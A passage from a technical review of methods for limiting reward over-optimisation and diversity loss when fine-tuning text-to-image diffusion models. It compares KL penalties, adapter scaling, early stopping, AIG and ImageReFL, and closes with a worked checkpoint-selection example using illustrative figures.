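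If a base model draws hands correctly one time in 100, correct hands need a score advantage of λ ln 99, or about 4.6λ, to appear in half the pictures under p*. An equally rare exploit needs the same advantage, because the penalty depends on how often the base model makes a picture, not on whether people like it.

Jena and colleagues also object to applying the penalty equally to all steps, which they call indiscriminate regularisation. Penalising every token makes sense for a language model, they argue, because all the tokens are part of its answer. An image generator's intermediate latents are not part of the final picture. Its early steps determine which picture emerges, while the late ones determine only the details. To keep variety and still allow a new style, the penalty should be strong in the early steps and weak in the late ones.

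This is a good argument, but their sweep doesn't test it. With K = 1, the penalty acted directly on the last step, where by this reasoning it does the least good and the most harm. Poor results there aren't evidence against a penalty that covers the whole chain or one concentrated in the early steps.

One way round reference mismatch is to move the anchor during training, as *GARDO* does.

### Anchoring to data, weights or vector length

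ReFL's extra training on captioned images is also an anchor. It adds the ordinary pre-training loss to the reward loss:

−r + ρ ‖ε − ε_θ(α_t x + σ_t ε, c, t)‖²

Here x is a real image with caption c, and ρ is a weight. This loss pulls the model towards the captioned images rather than towards the base model. That can help when the images are good photographs with features the base model lacks, but mediocre images would pull the model towards mediocre pictures. The loss covers all noise levels, including the early ones that determine the composition, whereas ReFL's reward gradient reaches only late steps.

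The weakness of a loss computed on captioned images is that it doesn't use the generator's own images. If the captions describe street scenes and the reward prompts describe dragons, the loss mostly preserves how the model generates street scenes. A KL penalty compares the model being trained with the starting model on the same prompts and latents used in reward training.

Weight decay is the method that takes the least compute to keep the model close to its starting point. At every update, the optimiser multiplies each trained weight by 1 − ηω, where η is the learning rate and ω the decay rate. With a LoRA adapter, this pulls the model towards the base model, because an adapter of zeros leaves the base model unchanged. In full fine-tuning, it doesn't keep the model close to its starting point, because it pulls all the network's weights towards zero instead of their starting values.

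At common settings, the pull from weight decay is negligible. Liang and colleagues set both the learning rate and the decay rate to 1e-4 and trained for 300 iterations of four updates each. On its own, decay would have shrunk the weights by about 0.001% over the whole run. In one of Clark and colleagues' small runs, with 2,000 updates at a learning rate of 4e-4, halving the adapter's product BA would take a decay rate of about 0.43. The usual default in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is 0.01. Even strong decay shrinks a weight that improves hands as readily as one that adds gloss.

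### Limiting the length of the predictions

A norm constraint restrains only one feature of the model's predictions. Reward training makes the velocities of flow-matching models too long, and Pan and colleagues link this to harsh contrast and over-sharp edges. Their method, NormGuard (June 2026), adds the penalty

λ · max{0, (‖v_θ‖² − ‖v_base‖²) / ‖v_base‖²}

where v_θ and v_base are the two models' velocities at the same latent. A velocity 10% longer than the base model's costs 0.21λ. One that is shorter, or equally long with a different direction, costs nothing. This leaves the model free to change what it draws, which a KL penalty does not.

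Shortening the velocities only when generating pictures is simpler than limiting them during training, and it works for the excess length that classifier-free guidance causes. But when Pan and colleagues tried it on reward-trained models, the pictures still had over-sharp edges and unnatural lighting. PickScore hardly changed, and HPSv2 fell from 0.308 to 0.300 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They conclude that the rest of the network has adapted to the longer velocities, so the limit has to apply during training.

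Language models judged quality, and RealScore measured realism. RealScore comes from a detector of generated images and is higher for pictures that resemble photographs. The penalty raised it in six of seven settings. The largest rise was from 0.218 to 0.299, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on HPSv2, and the one fall was from 0.283 to 0.269. Slower training does not fully explain the benefit. In one setting on FLUX.2, the model trained with the penalty had a higher PickScore and RealScore after 200 iterations than the model trained without it had after 160, 180 or 200.

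The penalty also worked alongside a KL penalty. With a KL weight of 0.001, adding it raised RealScore from 0.256 to 0.329 and lowered PickScore from 0.903 to 0.899. Of the strengths tested, λ = 1 gave the highest PickScore after 200 iterations, and λ = 10 slightly slowed early progress.

A limit on the length of velocities can't be relied on to prevent mode collapse, because a model could send every starting noise to the same picture by changing only their directions. Pan and colleagues measured quality and realism, not variety, and none of their runs used reward gradients. Adding the penalty to a reward-gradient run would be easy, since computing it requires only the two velocities at one latent.

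### Using the reward gradient to reach the target

Adding a penalty to DRaFT or ReFL is the simplest way to aim at p*. Several newer methods start from p* and work out what each sampling step should do to reach it. For a latent x at step t, define

V_t(x) = λ log E_base[exp(r(x_0)/λ) | x_t = x]

This is the soft value of the latent. It summarises the scores of all the pictures that the base model might still produce from there, with more weight on the high ones. To reach p*, each step should shift its mean away from the base model's mean by approximately

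(s_t² / λ) ∇V_{t−1}

The shift follows the slope of the value V, and a larger λ makes it smaller. A reward gradient can supply that slope. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate V.

**VARD** learns it. Dai and colleagues train a second network to predict the final score from a noisy latent. For preference rewards, that network is the reward model itself with a LoRA adapter, and it needs only eight training steps with 32 pictures each before it is accurate enough to start. The generator then takes one sampling step, and so does the base model from the same latent. The loss is

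−V(x_{t−1}) + η ‖x_{t−1} − x_{t−1}^base‖²

The squared distance has the same gradient as the KL divergence, up to a constant factor. The paper prints this term with the opposite sign in its final loss, which would reward distance, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign. VARD's network predicts the average score, not the soft value, so VARD targets p* only approximately. VARD can also use rewards that have no gradient, such as the size of a JPEG file, because the gradient comes from the learned network.

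Dai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with 160,000 pictures and tested it on new prompts. VARD scored 0.3589 with the penalty and 0.3575 without it, so the penalty did not lower the reward in this test. DRaFT-LV scored 0.3536. When they trained on the aesthetic score, PickScore or ImageReward instead and used HPSv2 as a held-out reward, the version with the penalty again scored highest.

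The VARD paper's evidence on diversity is indirect. For each prompt, it measures FID between the trained and the base model's pictures, and VARD stayed closest to the base model as the reward rose. But the penalty trains for this closeness, which is not the same as variety. Raising the penalty weight η kept the FID lower and slowed the rise in reward. The paper uses weights of 100 for the aesthetic score, 20 for ImageReward and 0.5 for PickScore, so the right value again depends heavily on the reward. For images, it trains only the last 10 of 50 steps, so the penalty didn't act directly on the steps that determine the composition.

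**SQDF** (Soft Q-based Diffusion Finetuning), which Kang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, needs no value network. It takes one step from x_t to x_{t−1}, predicts the finished picture from there, and uses that picture's score as the value:

V_{t−1} ≈ r(x̂_0(x_{t−1}))

The reward gradient passes through the prediction and one sampling step. The ordinary one-step prediction is too blurry when the latent is noisy, so Kang and colleagues use a consistency model, which is trained to jump from a noisy latent to a clean image in one step. They also store earlier images so that training can return to rare, high-scoring ones.

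A third addition bears on the objection to charging all steps alike. The loss at step t is

−γ^(t−1) r(x̂_0(x_{t−1})) + λ KL_t

where KL_t is that step's divergence and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The factor weakens the reward in the early steps, where t is large, and leaves the penalty at full strength. With γ = 0.95, the penalty weighs about 12 times as much against the reward at the first of 50 steps as at the last. Kang and colleagues chose the factor because early steps have little influence on the final picture and their value estimates are unreliable. It also produces the pattern that Jena and colleagues recommend, strong restraint early and weak restraint late.

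SQDF was compared on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ReFL and with versions of DRaFT and DDPO trained with and without a KL penalty, using three random seeds. It reportedly reached higher target rewards while preserving the diversity that ReFL and DRaFT lost without a penalty. DDPO did not reach a comparable aesthetic score.

**Adjoint Matching**, which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues published in 2024, deals with a flaw in the step-by-step penalty. The penalty charges the path from the starting noise to the picture, but training can't change how often each starting noise occurs. Suppose noise A leads the base model to pictures that score 0.30, and noise B to pictures that score 0.28. Under p*, the pictures from A should become more common, but the sampler still draws A and B equally often. In formulas, the best path from a starting noise x_T has the probability

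p_base(path) · exp(r(x_0)/λ) / Z(x_T)

and Z differs from one starting noise to another, so the finished pictures don't follow p*. One remedy, which Kang and colleagues attribute to Uehara and colleagues, is to train the distribution of the starting noise as well. Adjoint Matching instead uses a "memoryless" sampler, which adds so much noise along the way that the finished picture no longer depends on x_T. Z is then the same for every start and the flaw disappears. The adjoint in the name is the derivative of the final score with respect to an intermediate latent, and the network learns to match its shift at each step to it. A noise-free sampler such as DDIM can't be memoryless.

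**Gradient-informed GFlowNets**, from a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, use a different training method to reach the same kind of target. A GFlowNet is a generator trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to a positive weight, whereas ordinary reward training pushes a generator toward the object with the largest weight. If the weight is p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/λ), the result is p*, so two pictures with the same reward should appear equally often if the base model made them equally often. Liu and colleagues use the reward gradient to speed up this training, and they present the method as a way to preserve diversity.

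All four methods share the limits of their target distribution, p*. If HPSv2 scores glossy pictures too highly and the base model often makes them, a model that samples p* perfectly will produce glossier pictures than the base model, though they will still differ from one another in many ways.

### Does the penalty only buy time?

In May 2026 Liang and colleagues reported that a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward in their reinforcement learning runs. But at similar rewards, reward hacking looked much the same with or without the penalty. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long training takes and does not correct the reward's errors.

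A simple calculation shows when this should happen. Suppose pictures have two independent traits that each raise the score by 1 per unit, but people like only one of them. Both traits have a standard deviation of 1 in the base model. Without a penalty, training raises their averages at the same rate. With a penalty, each average is 1/λ higher in p* than in the base model. Both models therefore combine improvement and exploit in the same proportion, so no one could tell them apart at equal reward.

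The result changes if the base model's images vary little in the trait that only the scorer rewards. With a standard deviation of 0.1, p* raises that trait by only 0.01/λ, and 99% of the gain in score comes from the trait that people like. Without a penalty, the two traits still contribute equally. So the penalty should do more than delay reward hacking when the base model rarely produces the exploit. The faults that Liang and colleagues saw include plain backgrounds and strong colours, which base models often produce. This may be why the penalty made so little difference.

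p* has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of all distributions with the same average reward. In the one-variable example, the penalised model keeps more variety than the unpenalised one at equal reward. Training with λ = 1/3 settles at a reward of −0.25 with σ = 0.5. A run without a penalty passes the same reward after about 11 steps, when σ has already fallen to 0.32, and then goes on to collapse.

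Liang and colleagues' finding is a brief remark on how the pictures looked, without measurements or the weight of the penalty. Pan and colleagues' results, again from reinforcement learning, allow a rough numerical check. On FLUX.2, a run with a KL weight of 0.0001 had a RealScore of 0.270 at a PickScore of 0.900, while a run without a penalty had a RealScore of 0.252 at a PickScore of 0.901. A run with a KL weight of 0.001 had a RealScore of 0.256 at a PickScore of 0.903, while the run without a penalty would have had a RealScore of about 0.245 at the same PickScore. Both comparisons favour the penalty, but the differences are small and come from single runs.

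The higher held-out scores from Dai and colleagues, whose method uses gradients, also suggest a real benefit. But those scores come from HPSv2, which shares errors with PickScore, one of the rewards they trained on.

A better experiment would train one generator with reward gradients and apply the penalty at every sampling step. It would test several values of λ and continue each run until the reward stopped rising. Two controls would run without a penalty, one at the normal learning rate and one at a much lower rate. If the penalty only delays reward hacking and loss of diversity, it should do no better than slower training. Each penalised model would be compared with the control checkpoint that has the same training reward, using the measurements from the checkpoint protocol and blind human judgements of whole sets of pictures.

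If the penalised models produced more varied images that were just as glossy, the penalty would reduce mode collapse but not reward hacking. If they scored the same on every measure as the control trained at a lower learning rate, lowering the learning rate would work as well as the penalty without the extra forward passes.

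## Stopping early, scaling the adapter back and choosing the model to keep

Anyone who trains with a KL penalty has to choose its weight before training, and trying another weight takes another run. Other safeguards work on a finished run. A developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, scale the adapter down, or use the base model for some of the sampling steps. None of these requires more training, so comparing many settings takes only the time to generate and measure the pictures.

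### Picking a checkpoint

Early stopping, as Clark and colleagues use the term, means evaluating checkpoints from the whole run instead of only the last one. Training can therefore run too long without harm if it saves enough checkpoints. Adapter checkpoints take little storage. An 800,000-parameter adapter like the one Prabhudesai and colleagues trained takes up 3.2 MB in 32-bit numbers, while a full copy of Stable Diffusion, with 800 million parameters, takes up 3.2 GB.

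A run needs the most checkpoints early on, because the weights often change fastest then. In Clark and colleagues' large runs, the learning rate stayed constant for the first 100 updates and then fell steadily to a tenth of its initial value by update 10,000.

The training reward can't be used to choose which checkpoint to keep, because reward hacking raises it too. It is usually highest at or near the last checkpoint, so choosing by it amounts to not stopping early.

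A held-out reward is a better guide to over-optimisation but a poor guide to variety. In the one-variable example, the training reward peaks at a = 2. Suppose a held-out reward has the same shape but peaks at 1.5. As training moves the typical output μ from 0 towards 2, the average held-out reward is highest after about 15 steps, when μ is 1.6. Stopping there avoids most of the overshoot, but the variety σ has already fallen from 1 to 0.2. Some of this loss raises the average held-out reward, because each output is scored separately and the average rises as the outputs gather near the peak. This is why the average is highest slightly after μ has passed 1.5.

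Choosing a checkpoint therefore also requires a measure of variety, such as the average distance between pictures for the same prompt. A simple rule is to set a minimum for variety and, among the checkpoints above it, keep the one with the highest held-out reward. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) reports rewards that its models were not trained on and plots reward against diversity.

Held-out scores are noisy, so one low score is not a good reason to end a run. It is safer to train for several more checkpoints and return to an earlier one if the scores don't recover. Liang and colleagues call early stopping "an important practical safeguard" even for training on several rewards at once.

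### Scaling the adapter

Adapter scaling multiplies the trained change by a number s between 0 and 1:

θ = θ_base + s · θ_LoRA

Multiplying the adapter's weights by s gives the base model at s = 0 and the fully trained model at s = 1. Clark and colleagues found that the pictures changed smoothly between the two, and they suggest that users could adjust s much as they adjust the guidance weight. For their large model, trained on three rewards, they used s = 0.75 to reduce overfitting to them.

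The scale applies to the product BA of the adapter's two matrices, so code that multiplies both A and B by 0.75 scales the product by about 0.56. After choosing a scale, a user can add the scaled product to the base weights, and generation then takes no longer than with the base model.

Jena and colleagues argue that scaling is equivalent to a penalty during training. Let f(θ) be the loss, which is the average reward with its sign reversed, and suppose that training has reached a minimum at θ* = θ_base + θ_LoRA. The slope there is zero, so close to θ* the loss is approximately

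f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction (with the usual factor of ½ included in it). Now add a penalty of strength α for distance from the base model, weighted by the same curvature:

α (θ − θ_base)ᵀ H (θ − θ_base)

At the new minimum the two gradients cancel:

H(θ − θ*) + αH(θ − θ_base) = 0

Substituting θ* = θ_base + θ_LoRA gives the solution

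θ = θ_base + θ_LoRA / (1 + α)

So s = 1/(1 + α). A scale of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of α = 1/3, and a scale of 0.5 to α = 1.

The curvature weighting is essential to the result. Jena and colleagues state the result for Tikhonov (L2) regularisation, which usually means the plain squared distance between the weights, but their proof uses the curvature-weighted distance. The table compares the two distances at α = 1/3.

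| Curvature of the loss in one direction | Share of the change kept, weighted penalty | Share kept, plain squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 97% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 23% |

A plain penalty keeps nearly all of a change that strongly affects the score and undoes most of a change that hardly affects it. Scaling the adapter back reduces both by the same proportion. For example, if gloss sharply raises the score, the penalty leaves most of the gloss, while scaling reduces the weight change that causes it by a quarter.

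### Testing the convexity assumption

The derivation assumes that θ* is a minimum of the loss and that the loss is locally convex around it, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. A run that ends while its score is still rising has not reached a minimum, so the slope at θ* is not zero and the approximation leaves out a term.

Another problem is that local convexity describes the loss only near θ*, and a model scaled to s = 0.5 is halfway back to the base model. The formula holds there only if the loss keeps the same curvature over that whole distance. Jena and colleagues assume this but don't derive it from any property of image generators.

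The assumption can be tested on a finished adapter. Along the line between the two models, θ − θ* equals −(1 − s) θ_LoRA, so the approximate loss exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to (1 − s)². If the approximation holds all the way to the base model, the scaled model keeps this share of the gain in training reward:

1 − (1 − s)²

The predicted share of the full reward gain is 44% at s = 0.25, 75% at s = 0.5 and 94% at s = 0.75. Anyone can check these predictions by generating the test pictures at each scale and measuring the training reward. A gain of only 50% at s = 0.5 would suggest that the reward was still climbing when training ended. A reward that peaks below s = 1 would mean that θ* was not the best point on the line. If the reward fell below its values at both ends somewhere between them, the loss would not be convex along the line.

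This test covers only one direction in the space of weights, the one that scaling uses. The pictures in Clark and colleagues' series change smoothly, which makes a large dip unlikely for their models but doesn't establish the predicted percentages. If the test fails, scaling may still work well, but it can't be interpreted as a penalty of known strength.

### Do stopping and scaling do the same thing?

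In the one-variable example they do. After n training steps,

μ = a(1 − 0.9ⁿ) and σ = 0.9ⁿ

A run that continues to the end reaches μ = a and σ = 0. Scaling its change from the base model, where μ = 0 and σ = 1, gives

μ = s·a and σ = 1 − s

Models stopped early and models with the adapter scaled back both lie on the line σ = 1 − μ/a. Stopping after about 13 steps and scaling the finished model's adapter to s = 0.75 both give a typical output of μ = 0.75a and a variety of σ = 0.25. A KL penalty with λ = 1/3 reaches the same μ with σ = 0.5, twice the variety.

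The difference arises because only the KL penalty grows without limit as variety collapses. In this example, the penalty for lost variety that corresponds to scaling is α(σ − 1)²/2. It reaches only α/2 at complete collapse (σ = 0), so a strong enough reward can outweigh it.

Stopping early and scaling the adapter back give the same result here only because μ and σ approach their final values at the same rate. If each training step removed 19% of the remaining variety while μ still closed 10% of its gap, stopping at μ = 0.75a would leave σ at 0.06, while scaling would still leave it at 0.25. If each step removed only 1% of the variety, stopping would leave σ at 0.88, while scaling a fully collapsed model would still leave it at 0.25.

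Stopping early is better when the pictures improve before they become alike, and scaling the adapter back is better when variety disappears first. A real generator can show both patterns because variety in pose and lighting can shrink at different rates, so it makes sense to try several scales on several checkpoints instead of choosing one method in advance.

### Letting the base model start the picture

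Adapter scaling weakens the trained model equally at every sampling step. Jena and colleagues object to this as they do to a uniform KL penalty, because the early steps need the most protection. Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), mixes the two models' predictions at each step:

ε = γ(t) · ε_base(x_t, c, t) + [1 − γ(t)] · ε_θ(x_t, c, t)

The weight γ is 1 at the first sampling step, where t = T, and falls to 0 at the end. The base model therefore sets the composition and the trained model adds the finish. Jena and colleagues used the schedule

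γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t) / T)^p

with seven values of p from 1 to 5. A larger p keeps the base model in charge for longer, as the table of base-model weights shows.

| p | Start of sampling | Halfway | Three quarters done | Nine tenths done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

The same averaging works for flow-matching models, with velocities in place of noise predictions.

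AIG is loosely based on annealed importance sampling, a statistical method that moves samples gradually from an easy distribution to a difficult one. Since γ ends at 0, the final target is the trained model's own distribution, and a sampler that matched it exactly would reproduce the collapse. The pictures stay varied because sampling takes only a few steps and each picture moves to a high-scoring version nearby rather than to the highest-scoring picture overall.

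This works only if such a version exists near each of the base model's pictures. Jena and colleagues expect one to exist for changes in style but not for changes in the number or position of objects. If the prompt specifies three clocks and the base model starts the picture with two, the later steps can't easily add another. They report that picture quality improved greatly over the base model but that the match between pictures and prompts improved little.

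AIG also gives little protection against reward hacking that affects surface details. The trained model fully controls the end of sampling, so it can still add gloss or sharpen edges too much. On photograph prompts, AIG's pictures matched the text slightly less well than those from adapter scaling. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the cartoon-like look that AIG retains from the trained model.

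The method needs no new training, but it makes every picture slower to generate because each step runs the network twice, once with the adapter on and once with it off. If both versions use classifier-free guidance, each step takes four passes instead of two. The adapter also can't be merged into the base weights, because the sampler needs both versions.

### A hard switch between the models

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) avoids the double computation by using only one model at each step. Its combined generation runs the base model down to a chosen step T′ and the trained model from there to the end. This is AIG with γ dropping from 1 to 0 all at once, a schedule that Jena and colleagues mention but leave to future work.

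In Sorokin and colleagues' tests, the trained model worked best without guidance, so each of its steps took one network pass instead of the base model's two. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, combined generation used the base model for 10 steps and the trained model for 30, for a total of 50 passes per picture, compared with 80 for the base model alone. However, they note that combined generation needs two sets of weights. An adapter would reduce this to one set of base weights and a small file.

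An ordinary ReFL model needs many of the steps to improve a picture noticeably. Sorokin and colleagues suggest a reason. During ReFL training the model generates the whole picture, so it can already raise the score in the early steps and has less need to learn large changes for the late ones. Their training method, also called ImageReFL, removes this option:

1. It takes a real photograph and adds noise up to an intermediate level.
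2. The model removes the noise from there, and the reward gradient passes back through its last step.
3. The ordinary pre-training loss is added to limit overfitting.
4. Every fourth training step is an ordinary ReFL step, so that the model stays compatible with the early part of sampling.

With this training, 10 trained steps out of 40 were enough for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5 out of 40 for SDXL. The table gives the results for models trained on HPS-v2.1, using 400 prompts with five pictures each. Diversity is the average distance between pictures for the same prompt, measured with the image network DINO.

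| Generator and method | HPS-v2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReFL | 37.80 | 22.07 | 1.163 | 0.172 |
| ReFL with AIG | 36.07 | 21.89 | 1.024 | 0.231 |
| ReFL with combined generation | 36.83 | 22.00 | 1.070 | 0.220 |
| ImageReFL | 37.00 | 22.05 | 1.178 | 0.220 |
| SDXL, ReFL | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 0.153 |
| ReFL with AIG | 37.48 | 23.00 | 1.295 | 0.233 |
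| ReFL with combined generation | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 0.232 |
| ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 0.212 |

All three alternatives recovered variety but lowered the training reward. On SDXL, AIG and combined generation had almost the same diversity, but combined generation scored higher on both held-out rewards. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, AIG's pictures were more varied but scored lower. The table has no row for the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much of their original variety came back.

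In one study, 20 people cast 4,800 votes comparing rows of pictures from ImageReFL and ordinary ReFL. ImageReFL won 69% to 77% of the comparisons for diversity across the four combinations of generator and reward. For attractiveness, it won 69% to 73% in three of the combinations, but only 46% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPS-v2.1. The study tested the new training method and the switch together, so it doesn't measure what the switch alone would do for an existing model.

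### Two direct comparisons

Clark and colleagues compared early stopping, adapter scaling and a KL penalty in 2023. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV and scored the results with PickScore. They tested early stopping by evaluating different checkpoints of a run, and adapter scaling by varying the scaling factor s. For the KL penalty, they trained a separate model for each penalty weight. Adapter scaling gave the best PickScore for a given HPSv2 score.

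The rates in the one-variable example suggest why scaling the adapter back might work better than stopping early. Training first makes the changes that raise the score fastest. If those include an exploit, an early checkpoint already has it at nearly full strength, while scaling back a later checkpoint's adapter weakens it along with the other changes. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

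The design of the comparison also limits what can be concluded from the ranking. PickScore is only a partly independent check on HPSv2. The comparison includes no measure of variety and no human votes, and Clark and colleagues show the results only as curves. They also put the KL penalty at a disadvantage by computing it only at the last denoising step, where it does little to protect the composition.

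In 2024, Jena and colleagues compared the KL penalty, adapter scaling and AIG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each trained on PickScore and on HPSv2. They generated more than 149,600 pictures for each of the four combinations of model and reward. They plotted the training reward against several measures of distance from the base model, including FID, recall and their spectral distance. They did not test early stopping.

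AIG gave the best balance in the models trained on PickScore and, by a smaller margin, in those trained on HPSv2. Of the other two methods, scaling tended to beat the KL penalty after training on PickScore, but the order seemed to reverse after training on HPSv2.

Clark and colleagues also trained on HPSv2 but found scaling better than KL, perhaps because the two groups measured different things. Clark and colleagues measured how much of the gain carried over to another scorer, while Jena and colleagues measured how much of the base model's spread remained. Scaling could be better at limiting exploits and worse at protecting variety, as it is in the one-variable example. Neither group measured both, so the evidence is too thin to confirm this.

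Jena and colleagues' plots also can't show whether AIG limits reward hacking, because they plot the same reward that was used in training, so a method that preserved an exploit would score well. Their KL penalty, too, acted directly on only the last step.

The user study compared AIG only with DRaFT without any safeguard. People strongly preferred AIG for diversity and also preferred it for quality. This supports using AIG over doing nothing, but not over scaling the adapter back, which takes less compute at generation time.

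Both comparisons used generators from 2022 and 2023. Sorokin and colleagues repeated part of the second in 2025 on similar generators and got a result less favourable to AIG. Adapter scaling is still used as a baseline. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) varies the adapter scale of a DRaFT model to trace its trade-off between reward and FID, then adds L2 regularisation at the best scale. The rankings from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL may not hold for newer flow-matching generators, so the methods are worth testing on the model in question.

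### A worked selection

Suppose a team has trained an adapter on HPSv2 for 2,000 updates and wants to keep one model. They take checkpoints at 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 updates and try each at four scales, which gives 16 candidates. They generate 256 test pictures with each candidate, as in the checkpoint protocol, and two sets with the base model to estimate how much the measurements vary by chance.

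The held-out reward is ImageReward. In the made-up results below, the first number is the gain in held-out reward, measured in standard deviations of the base model's scores. The second is the share of the base model's within-prompt variety that remains.

| Updates | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.05, 99% | 0.12, 97% | 0.20, 95% | 0.28, 92% |
| 500 | 0.12, 98% | 0.25, 95% | 0.37, 90% | 0.45, 84% |
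| 1,000 | 0.20, 96% | 0.42, 91% | 0.55, 82% | 0.58, 70% |
| 2,000 | 0.25, 94% | 0.50, 87% | 0.52, 71% | 0.30, 48% |

Choosing by training reward would have meant keeping the last checkpoint at full adapter strength, which has lost half its variety and much of its gain in held-out reward. Choosing by held-out reward alone would have meant keeping the checkpoint from 1,000 updates, also at full strength, which has 70% of the variety.

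The team sets its rejection rules before looking at the results. It rejects a candidate if any of these is true:

- The held-out gain is no larger than the difference between the two base-model sets, here 0.06.
- Prompt fidelity has fallen by more than the difference between those two sets.
- Less than 85% of the variety remains on average, or less than 60% for any single prompt.
- Average saturation or fine detail on photograph prompts has moved by more than one standard deviation of the base model's values.

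These limits depend on how the generator will be used. A tool that offers four pictures to choose from needs more variety than one that returns a single picture.

The variety rule removes five candidates, and the rule on held-out gain removes another, 250 updates at s = 0.25. Of the ten that remain, 2,000 updates at s = 0.5 has the highest held-out reward. If its photographs are still oversaturated, the last rule removes it. The next best is then 1,000 updates at s = 0.5, with a gain of 0.42, followed by 500 updates at s = 0.75, with 0.37. The gap between these two is smaller than the chance difference of 0.06, so the grid can't show which is better.

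Both then go through a blind comparison with new prompts, in which people see sets of pictures rather than single ones. New prompts matter because the top score in a large grid is partly due to luck. If 16 equally good candidates had independent measurement errors, the highest score would be about 1.8 standard errors too high. Using the same prompts and noises for all candidates reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. ImageReward has also been used in the selection, so the final check needs a scorer the team hasn't yet used, such as a question-answering test.

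The grid and the two base-model sets contain 4,608 pictures in total. Generating them takes just under 4 hours on one H100, assuming three seconds per picture. A training run like those of Jena and colleagues takes 32 H100-hours, so training and generation together take about 36. Their sweep of eight KL weights took 256 H100-hours, about seven times as much, not including the time to measure the resulting models.

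If late checkpoints produce polished pictures with little variety, the team can also try AIG or a hard switch on them. AIG's total added compute depends on how many pictures the model will make. If AIG adds three seconds per picture, about 270,000 pictures will use up the 224 H100-hours saved by not training seven more models. A hard switch avoids most of that added compute.

Training with a KL penalty can still produce models that no checkpoint or scale provides, as it does in the one-variable example. If the rules reject all 16 candidates, it makes sense to check which rule rejected the most. If the main problem is too little variety, the next thing to try is probably a new run with a penalty on the early sampling steps. If colours are oversaturated or images follow the prompt poorly at every useful scale, the reward probably needs to change.
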